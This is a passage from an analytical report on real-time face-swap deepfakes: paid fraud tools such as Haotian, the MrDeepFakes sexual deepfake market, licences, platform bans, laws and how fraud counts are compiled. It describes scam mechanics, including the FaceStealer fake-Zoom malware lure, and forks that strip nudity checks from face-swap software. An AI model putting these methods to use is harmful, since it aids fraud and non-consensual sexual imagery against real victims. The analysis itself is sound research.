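Published prices for Haotian differ, possibly because the reports describe different packages or years. Huxiu reports $1,998 a year for the software and its library of faces, plus $498 for a custom face. Frank on Fraud reports a range of $1,200 to $9,900.

At Huxiu's prices, one year with one custom face costs $2,496. The customer also needs an RTX 4080 graphics card or better. Buying a newer RTX 5080 for about $1,500 would bring the total to about $4,000, plus the rest of the computer. That is far more than the software cost in the demonstrations described earlier.

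The company's cryptocurrency wallet had received more than $4 million since October 2023. Huxiu's article gives this figure as a running total, though its headline summary presents it as annual income. Over the 31 months to May 2026, when 404 Media published its investigation, $4 million averages about $130,000 a month, or $1.5 million a year.

Huxiu's figure of nearly 2,000 buyers appears to be $4 million divided by $1,998, which is 2,002, rather than a count of customers. Renewals, custom faces and packages costing up to $9,900 would mean fewer separate buyers, while sales at $1,200 would mean more. Haotian's Telegram groups have more than 10,000 members, but joining is free, so members aren't necessarily buyers.

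Haotian has competitors. According to Huxiu, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted more than ten vendors selling deepfake software to fraud groups through Telegram markets in Southeast Asia.

### Why pay when free programs exist?

404 Media found that Haotian is probably based on open-source face-swapping tools and that its real value is the technical support, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. Staff install the program remotely and update it as the models change. Customers can also book a home visit in parts of Cambodia, where the company has its headquarters.

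Free programs rarely come with this kind of help, and the novices in Mehta and colleagues' experiment often got stuck on code that wouldn't run.

Technical support can also improve the video. VerSprite's engineers nearly doubled Deep-Live-Cam's speed on a laptop version of the RTX 4080, the card that Haotian requires. A fraud group without engineers might be willing to pay $1,998 for a similar improvement. Over a year, that is about $5.50 a day, a small expense if several people depend on the software for their work.

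It is less clear that Haotian's swaps are better or more stable than what a skilled person can get for free. Its advertisements include a comparison with open-source tools, but the company made it itself. The free programs JUMPSEC's staff used in 2026 also worked when a hand crossed the face. A fair test would run Haotian and VisoMaster on the same computer with the same performer and source face.

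If Haotian's program is a repackaged open-source swapper, its sales are consistent with Trend Micro's finding that criminal deepfake tools were becoming obsolete. Criminals have little reason to pay for a secret face-swapping model when free ones are good enough, but they still need someone to make the software work.

### The market for sexual deepfakes

These tools are probably misused more for sexual deepfakes than for fraud. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry estimate that 98% of online deepfakes are sexual. The paper studies MrDeepFakes, then the largest open website for sexual deepfakes, which hosted videos and had a forum where people could commission them.

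In November 2023 the site had about 43,000 videos showing some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. A group of 657 users had uploaded over 95% of the videos. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% were women, and most were actors or musicians.

MrDeepFakes' rules allowed only videos of celebrities, defined partly by having at least 100,000 or 200,000 followers, depending on the social network. The researchers checked 1,942 people and could not confirm that 271 of them (14%) met that standard. For 29, they found no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few followers. The 14% could be too high, because some people may have deleted their accounts after becoming targets. It could also be too low, because the researchers checked only the people who appeared most often, and private individuals are more likely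 to be among the rest.

The forum had 830 public requests offering to pay for a video. About 95% received a reply, typically within 16 hours. Few people discussed money openly, and the researchers found prices in only 58 posts. Sellers' advertised prices averaged $87.50, and just over a third were $100 or more. The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video. The highest figure was $1,500, which a moderator suggested paying a professional effects artist for a scene that was too difficult for AI.

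If every public request had led to a sale at the average price, sellers would have earned about $73,000 in total, far less than Haotian's income. The true total could be much higher because most negotiations were private and sellers also charged for downloads. One seller replied to 531 requests.

Most videos came from DeepFaceLab or Faceswap, older programs that users train on each person. Forum guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target. By 2023, a moderator had written a guide to Roop and Rope. Some members praised the results on simple footage, and others complained that the programs failed on difficult scenes. Moderators warned buyers against videos costing $10 to $50, which they considered too cheap to be any good.

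One-photo models matter here mainly because they make private people easier to target. Even on a site nominally limited to videos of celebrities, one buyer asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, and later wrote that a seller had delivered it within a week from "just a few photos".

For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's adult request board, dated November 2024 to September 2025. They classified 86% as requests for sexual fakes. Most of these requests appeared to concern private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The requests included face swaps, undressing people in photographs and generating entire clips, so they don't measure demand for face-swapping alone.

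### Safeguards in open code

Roop had a built-in check meant to stop it from processing nudity. Han and colleagues found nine forks of Roop among the programs that MrDeepFakes members linked to, and seven of them, including Rope, bypassed its protections. Members had also found ways around the safeguards in three of nine similar programs presented as safe for work.

If the code is open, one competent programmer can remove such a check for everyone else. The check might still stop a casual user who downloads the original and doesn't look further.

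The end of Roop's development did even less to limit supply. One fork, roop-unleashed, was still being updated on 30 December 2024 and had been forked 562 times, according to Ecosyste.ms.

### Licences for the swapping model

InsightFace controls the rights to inswapper_128, the model that many of these programs use. Under the terms in InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI*, anyone may use the company's code, even commercially, but its trained models are free only for non-commercial academic research. A business has to buy a licence to use inswapper_128. InsightFace also reviews how each customer intends to use its face-swapping models and refuses to license them for harmful or illegal purposes.

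Taken literally, the free terms exclude most of the model's users, including hobbyists who swap faces for fun. But a licence deters only people who care about breaking it. A fraudster who plans to steal money is unlikely to worry about a copyright claim or to submit an application for InsightFace to review.

Identifiable companies do respond to licence restrictions. RunDiffusion, which rents out computers with AI programs installed, stopped supplying the inswapper_128 model because of its licence, although customers can still add a copy themselves.

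InsightFace has also stopped maintaining the public version and now directs users to its own product, Picsi.Ai, for higher-resolution swaps. The company could block a customer of that service, but not someone running Rope at home. It also has a commercial reason to prefer the service, so the change isn't purely a safety measure. The old file still works without maintenance, and free programs continue to use it.

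### Bans by websites and hosts

Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a survey of the technologies behind sexual deepfakes. The ban gave the new specialist site its first users.

In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfake models on Colab, a service that lets users run code on Google's computers, sometimes for free. Han and colleagues found that MrDeepFakes members soon complained of interrupted sessions and began sharing workarounds. Some were still reporting errors in July 2024. The researchers think such bans raise the cost of making deepfakes and may discourage people with less money or skill. That seems right for DeepFaceLab, which needs long training runs, but much less so for Rope, which users don't have to train.

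GitHub, where developers publish most of these programs, argued in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) that open research on synthetic media was valuable but that it could not tolerate tools designed to make non-consensual sexual images or spread disinformation. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, the creation of non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material or violent extremist content. The policy doesn't list fraud, although GitHub's other rules may cover it.

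GitHub judges each project in context, including how its developers configure and market it. It must do so because the same code can serve a film studio or an abuser, but this leaves developers unsure whether their projects are allowed. In the discussion of GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one developer asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, and the many programs built to work with it.

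The most prominent removal was that of DeepFaceLab, whose main repository GitHub disabled in August 2024 for breaking its terms of service, according to Han and colleagues. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, had earlier complained that the project's page linked directly to MrDeepFakes. The group counted more than 38,000 stars and over 8,700 copies of DeepFaceLab on GitHub. An archived version is still on the site, so either the removal didn't last or it missed some copies.

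Programs less obviously linked to abuse, such as Deep-Live-Cam, have stayed on GitHub. GitHub's rule probably discourages developers from advertising a program for sexual use, but it doesn't keep a capable face-swapper off the site if they present it as a general tool.

### Laws

The main American law on sexual deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed it in May 2025. It made publishing intimate images, including AI forgeries, without consent a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Platforms must remove such material within 48 hours of a report, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The Act applies to people who publish the images and to sites that host them, so having a copy of Rope is not in itself an offence under it.

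MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the bill. The site's operators said they closed it because a critical service provider had permanently stopped serving them. The timing suggests a connection with the bill, but nobody has confirmed one.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether activity then fell on three other sites: 4chan and two they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. For each site, they estimated what activity in the deepfake section would have been without the bill and the closure. They did this by combining activity in other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section before the vote. If the combination predicts 1,000 posts in a week and the deepfake section has 1,200, the estimated effect is 200 extra posts.

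The table shows the average difference over the 23 weeks after the vote. To judge whether each increase was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if the events had affected them instead. The last column ranks the deepfake section among them by how far it departed from its prediction, adjusted for how well the prediction fit before the vote.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Rank |
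|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 1st of 51 |

Ranking first of ten would happen by chance 10% of the time, so the 4chan result is weak evidence on its own. The other two results are stronger. Website B also had separate categories for fakes and celebrities, and neither changed significantly.

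These results are good evidence that activity on the surviving sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused an increase. Website A's growth began in mid-March, before the House vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Image generators were also improving, which could have increased posts in AI sections without affecting other pornography. The study also leaves out the activity that disappeared with MrDeepFakes, so it can't show whether total activity rose or fell.

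The data end in September 2025. In June 2026, the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security used the law to seize the domain names of two websites that hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women, Malwarebytes reported. A seizure makes a site harder to find, at least until its operators choose another address, but it does not delete videos that visitors have saved or the software that made them.

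The threat of prosecution may still persuade some skilled people to stop. In February 2024, when MrDeepFakes members asked about a possible federal ban, a staff member replied that it would be a chance to "finally do something else with my life", according to Han and colleagues. If 657 people supplied 95% of the site's videos, it could matter if even a few dozen of the most active left. One-photo models weaken this effect, because people who can make an acceptable video at home no longer need an expert.

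The World Economic Forum's paper recommends wider use of laws like one proposed in Denmark, which would give people copyright over their own face, voice and body. This could help someone act against a person or company that copies their face, but it would not restrict the software and would do little against an anonymous scammer in another country.

Laws aimed at the tools face the same problem as GitHub's rule. Ding and Suresh (2025) identified nearly 200 programs for undressing people in photographs, alongside open-source face-swapping models, and argued that current governance of AI-generated content fails to control either. Legislators can define an undressing program by its purpose and act against the company that sells it, but Rope has many harmless uses, and its developer stopped updating it in 2024. A ban could make Rope and inswapper_128 harder to find, but the copies people already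 have would still work offline.

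## Reported cases and counts of fraud

Investigators have described only a few frauds by fake video call in any detail, and they rarely name the software. In two of the best-documented cases, the thieves played recordings instead of swapping faces live. Most published totals for "AI fraud" or "face-swap attacks" count something other than fraud by fake video call, usually a much broader category.

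### The Hong Kong transfer of 2024

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent thieves about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police reveal small rise in number of online scams* names Arup as the victim. The employee had received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, then an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* reported that everybody on the video calls except the victim was fake. The employee had sent the money in 15 transfers by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

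The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. Police believed that the thieves had made the conference in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The employee and the thieves did not interact during the conference. After giving the instruction, the fake officer ended the meeting on a pretext, and the thieves sent further orders by instant message.

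This was therefore a pre-rendered deepfake, and it may not have been a face swap. The thieves started from real footage of the officer, which would suit lip-syncing at least as well as face-swapping, because lip-syncing needs no actor. The government did not identify the program in its account. The police were still investigating in June 2024.

An unexpected question might have exposed the recording, which couldn't answer, but the thieves could have blamed a poor connection for the silence. Telephoning the real officer would have been a better check.

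A second company lost nearly HK$4 million (about US$510,000) in May 2024. A WhatsApp message, again supposedly from a British chief financial officer, led to a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. Police believed the thieves had altered public videos and played them during the meeting. That case was also unsolved in June.

In Hong Kong's first detected fraud with face-swapping software, a gang allegedly used stolen identities and "an AI face-swapping programme" to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000 (about US$26,000) between September 2022 and July 2023. Police arrested nine people in August 2023. The Hong Kong Government doesn't name the program or say whether the swaps were live.

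Arup's loss makes up about 98% of the money in these three cases. The only one that officials described as face-swapping accounts for 0.1%.

### Romance scams and job interviews

In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance scam that had taken more than US$46 million. Members of the ring posed online as attractive women and used deepfakes when victims asked for a video call. Victims would soon notice that a recording couldn't respond to them, so the ring probably swapped faces in real time. Haotian AI sells software to this kind of scammer, but this ring may have used something else.

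The $46 million also doesn't measure how much the scammers made because of the face swaps. The victims had exchanged messages with the scammers and believed they had found a partner and a good investment. The video call may have removed some victims' last doubts, but others might have paid without it.

In a January 2025 public notice, *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion*, the FBI advised employers to check for face-swapping in video interviews. North Korean IT workers were using access to American companies' networks to steal data and earn money for their government. Unit 42's fake candidate, made in 70 minutes, shows that such a disguise is feasible, but the FBI's advice doesn't establish how many applicants used one.

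The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't match the voice, or a cough was heard but not seen. These signs suggest a faked voice more than a swapped face, and a bad connection can also put the lips and voice out of sync. In 2025, victims reported losing almost $13 million to employment scams that mentioned AI. According to the FBI, these applicants usually want access to a private network, which reported losses mostly don't measure.

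### FaceStealer

In November, the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) described the best-documented case of 2026, a scheme it calls FaceStealer, which had taken more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. The thieves mostly showed their targets genuine webcam recordings of people the targets knew, and hardly used deepfakes.

Suppose the attackers have already infected the computer of Lena, who works for a cryptocurrency company. They secretly record her webcam while she waits for a video chat to begin, and take over her Telegram account. They invite her colleague Omar to catch up from that account. They can read Lena's old messages to him, so the invitation sounds like her, and they may arrange the time through Calendly, a genuine scheduling service.

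Shortly before the meeting, Omar receives a link that looks like a Zoom address but leads to a copy of Zoom that the thieves control. He sees Lena waiting, often with several other people. Then "Lena" types that some of them can't hear him and that he needs to install an update or paste a line of code. The update is malware that lets the thieves take his cryptocurrency and his accounts. They have also been recording his webcam since he clicked the link, and can now use the footage to impersonate him to somebody else.

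The thieves use the supposed sound fault to persuade Omar to install the malware. It also gives them a reason to type, so they don't have to imitate Lena's voice or make her lips match new words.

For this purpose, a stolen recording is better than a face swap. It needs no GPU or acting, and it shows Lena's own hair, hands and mannerisms. Wrong mannerisms gave away some of JUMPSEC's impersonations. A deepfake detector should correctly classify the clip of Lena as genuine.

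Random gestures might still help against a recording. Omar could also call back, though not through Lena's Telegram account, because the thieves would answer. The simplest protection is to refuse to install anything or run any code during a call.

The same thieves also targeted people who maintain open-source software. Earlier in 2026, they lured the maintainer of an important JavaScript library into a fake Teams meeting with at least one person the maintainer recognised. According to the FBI, they nearly managed to infect other people's software through the library.

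The thieves have begun to add deepfakes, mainly of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry. They make these from public photographs or videos, and the results only have to look as good as webcam video. But in November 2026 the scheme still relied "overwhelmingly" on genuine recordings. The alert attributes the scheme to North Korean state hackers. Matthews (2026) reported in *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* that agents have seized more than 900 of the recordings, along with computer infrastructure used in the scheme.

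The scheme mostly showed real faces, but the headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) attributes the thefts to "Deepfake Video Calls". A tally of deepfake losses compiled from news headlines could therefore include this $400 million, which is almost 16 times Arup's loss.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI Related", with losses of about $893 million. These complaints accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses.

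The label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It covers complaints about scams that use chatbot-written messages or cloned voices. It would also cover a complaint about a worthless investment advertised as an AI trading system, even if the thieves used no AI. The FBI publishes no separate figure for face swaps or deepfake video.

The table lists the types of crime where a false face seems most useful. The third column gives the share of all 2025 complaints of that type.

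| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of type | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Romance and false friendship | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |

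Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million. Some of it involved fake videos of celebrities or chief executives, but the FBI also describes scammers who use AI to produce thousands of slightly different conversations. The published figures don't show how the money divides between the two.

Business email compromise, in which a thief poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, is the category closest to the Arup case. Only 135 of its 24,768 complaints mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints averaged about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the whole category, although a few very large losses could explain the difference. Some of the 135 probably involved a well-written email and no deepfake.

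The breakdown is also incomplete. The full list of AI-related crime types covers 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, which leaves out 8,868 complaints and roughly $95 million. The gap is odd because, according to the appendix, staff can add the AI label only after choosing a crime type. IC3's main table has a similar gap, so the cause may not be specific to AI-related complaints.

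These figures can't show a trend yet because the FBI marks the AI label as not captured for 2023 and 2024 in its comparisons for people aged 60 and over. That age group filed 3,143 of the 2025 complaints and reported $352 million of the losses.

### What Hong Kong's police counted

Hong Kong's police count a narrower category, deepfake fraud, and get very different numbers. They have kept separate statistics on it since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024, all described above. They had also found 21 deepfake videos of officials or celebrities online, but had no report of anyone losing money as a direct result.

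The legislator who asked for these figures cited a study in which deepfake scams in Hong Kong rose tenfold in a year. The police figures can't confirm this because they include one case from the first quarter of 2024 and none from the same quarter of 2023. The study may have counted attempts to fool identity checks, most of which are never reported to the police.

Hong Kong police recorded 11,565 technology crimes and no deepfake-related scams in the first five months of 2026, according to the Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). This doesn't show that such scams have stopped. Three cases in 17 months is an average of 0.9 per five months, and if cases occur independently at that rate, there is a 41% chance of a five-month period with none.

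These statistics don't include blackmail. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, from July 2026, reports 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but gives no figure for those involving AI. The police don't keep one because they regard AI as a tool, not a separate kind of crime. A case in which someone was threatened with a fake sexual video would therefore be indistinguishable from other blackmail in the published numbers.

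### Percentages without a starting number

Companies that sell identity checks publish much more dramatic figures. The best known are from iProov, which sells face verification and would gain customers if people believed its figures.

| Period | Kind of attack | Reported rise | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second half of 2022 | Novel face swaps | 295% | 4.0 |
| First to second half of 2023 | Face swaps | 704% | 8.0 |
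| 2023 to 2024 | Face swaps | 300% | 4.0 |
| 2023 to 2024 | Native virtual cameras | 2,665% | 27.7 |
| 2024 to 2025 | Injected video on iOS | 741% | 8.4 |

The 2022 figure is from The Paypers' *iProov releases report on biometric attack trends*. The others are from three iProov company announcements: *704% increase in face swap attacks reported as use of deepfakes skyrockets* (2024), *Crime-as-a-Service Networks Drive Explosive Surge in Digital Injection Attacks* (2025) and *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026). People also quote a 783% rise in injection attacks for 2024, but the 2025 announcement doesn't include that number.

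None of the three announcements gives the number of attacks before a rise. The closest is the 2024 announcement, in which iProov reports 50,000 to 100,000 "indiscriminate" attacks a month across 2022 and 2023 but doesn't say how many were face swaps. If face swaps were 0.1% of 50,000 attacks, a 704% rise would take them from 50 a month to 402. If they were 10%, the same rise would take them from 5,000 to 40,200, and a bank would plan quite differently for that.

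Readers would need the total number of checks, genuine and false, to interpret even a base figure. If iProov doubled its customers and nothing else changed, it would probably see about twice as many attacks. Better detection would also raise the count. A rate, such as face swaps per 100,000 checks, would correct for customer growth but not for better detection.

One attacker can also make many attempts. The Paypers describes bursts of 100 to 200 verification attempts about three times a week, or roughly 1,300 to 2,600 a month, perhaps from a few groups. Nobody loses money when the system rejects an attempt.

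Growth percentages for successive periods can count some of the same growth twice. Suppose there were 100 face-swap attacks in the first half of 2023. A 704% rise would bring the second half to 804 and the year to 904. A 300% rise on that total would give 3,616 attacks in 2024, an average of 1,808 per half-year. That is about 2.2 times the number in the second half of 2023, rather than four times, because attacks had already increased during 2023.

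Attacks on iOS rose by 14% in the first half of 2025 and by 1,151% in the second, each apparently compared with the same half of 2024, and by 741% over the year. These percentages are consistent only if, for every 100 attacks in the first half of 2024, there were about 177 in the second half, 114 in the first half of 2025 and about 2,220 in the second. Attacks would then have fallen by about a third between late 2024 and early 2025 before rising nineteenfold, which looks more like one or two campaigns than steady growth.

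iProov's *Threat Intelligence Report 2025* (2025) advises buyers to ask vendors which of "115,000 known attack combinations" they have tested. iProov got this figure by multiplying the numbers of tools it had documented, which were 127 face-swap tools, 91 virtual cameras and 10 emulators (programs that imitate a phone on a computer). The product is 115,570. Criminals may have tried only a few of these combinations, and many of the face-swap tools may share a swapping model, as Rope and Roop do.

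iProov further suggests that a low attack rate may mean greater danger, because criminals could already have got in unnoticed. That is possible, but if a rise and a fall can both be bad news, the attack rate tells a customer very little.

I still accept the direction of these figures. Free live face-swapping programs improved greatly over this period, so I would expect people to use them more against identity checks. No one outside the company knows how large the increase was.

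Surveys, by contrast, give a share of organisations but not the number of incidents. The 2026 announcement cites a Gartner study in which 37% of cybersecurity leaders said they had encountered deepfake incidents on video calls, and a Ponemon Institute finding that 41% of organisations had faced deepfake attacks on executives. One suspicious call is enough for a respondent to answer "yes", and the announcement doesn't explain how respondents knew that a call was fake. Compared with the 135 complaints to the FBI, these survey results suggest that most such incidents failed, went unreported, or weren't deepfakes.

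### Missing cases and unnamed tools

A fraud enters a deepfake count only if the victim notices the deepfake and reports it, and an official labels it correctly. In a hypothetical year with 1,000 deepfake frauds, if half the victims realise that the video was fake, a fifth of those report it and officials correctly label half of the reports, the count is 50. If publicity raises the share of victims who realise from 50% to 80%, the count rises by 60%, to 80, even though the number of frauds has not changed.

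Some victims never find out. In the Hong Kong loan fraud, the applications continued for about ten months, and police uncovered the gang through their own intelligence work. In the FBI's figures for investment fraud, complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8.6 billion in losses, but the bureau thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved.

Other victims may know about the fraud but not report it. A company may not want its customers to learn that an employee sent millions to a fraudster, and the FBI says victims of sexual blackmail are often too ashamed to ask for help.

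Reports can also miss deepfakes. Omar might well tell police that he saw a deepfake of Lena, because he knows the real Lena wasn't there. But FaceStealer's thieves sometimes waited months, or more than a year, before they emptied an account, so other victims may never connect the theft with a strange call.

Even when a face swap is confirmed, investigators can rarely identify the program that made it. Few people record their calls, and a saved video may show only that it was made with inswapper_128, which many programs use. To name the program, investigators would normally need the criminal's computer, a seller's records or a confession. Police had a chance to identify the program after the nine loan-fraud arrests, but the public account refers to it only as a "programme".

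iProov saw SwapFace, DeepFaceLive and Swapstream most often in attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric ID firms face the music on growing threat of generative AI*, an article on iProov's report covering 2023. This is the closest thing to a ranking of the tools used. Rope isn't among the three, which is unsurprising because it couldn't yet swap faces in a live call. None of the fraud cases described here has been publicly traced to Rope, but that is only weak evidence that criminals avoid it, because so few cases have been traced to any program.
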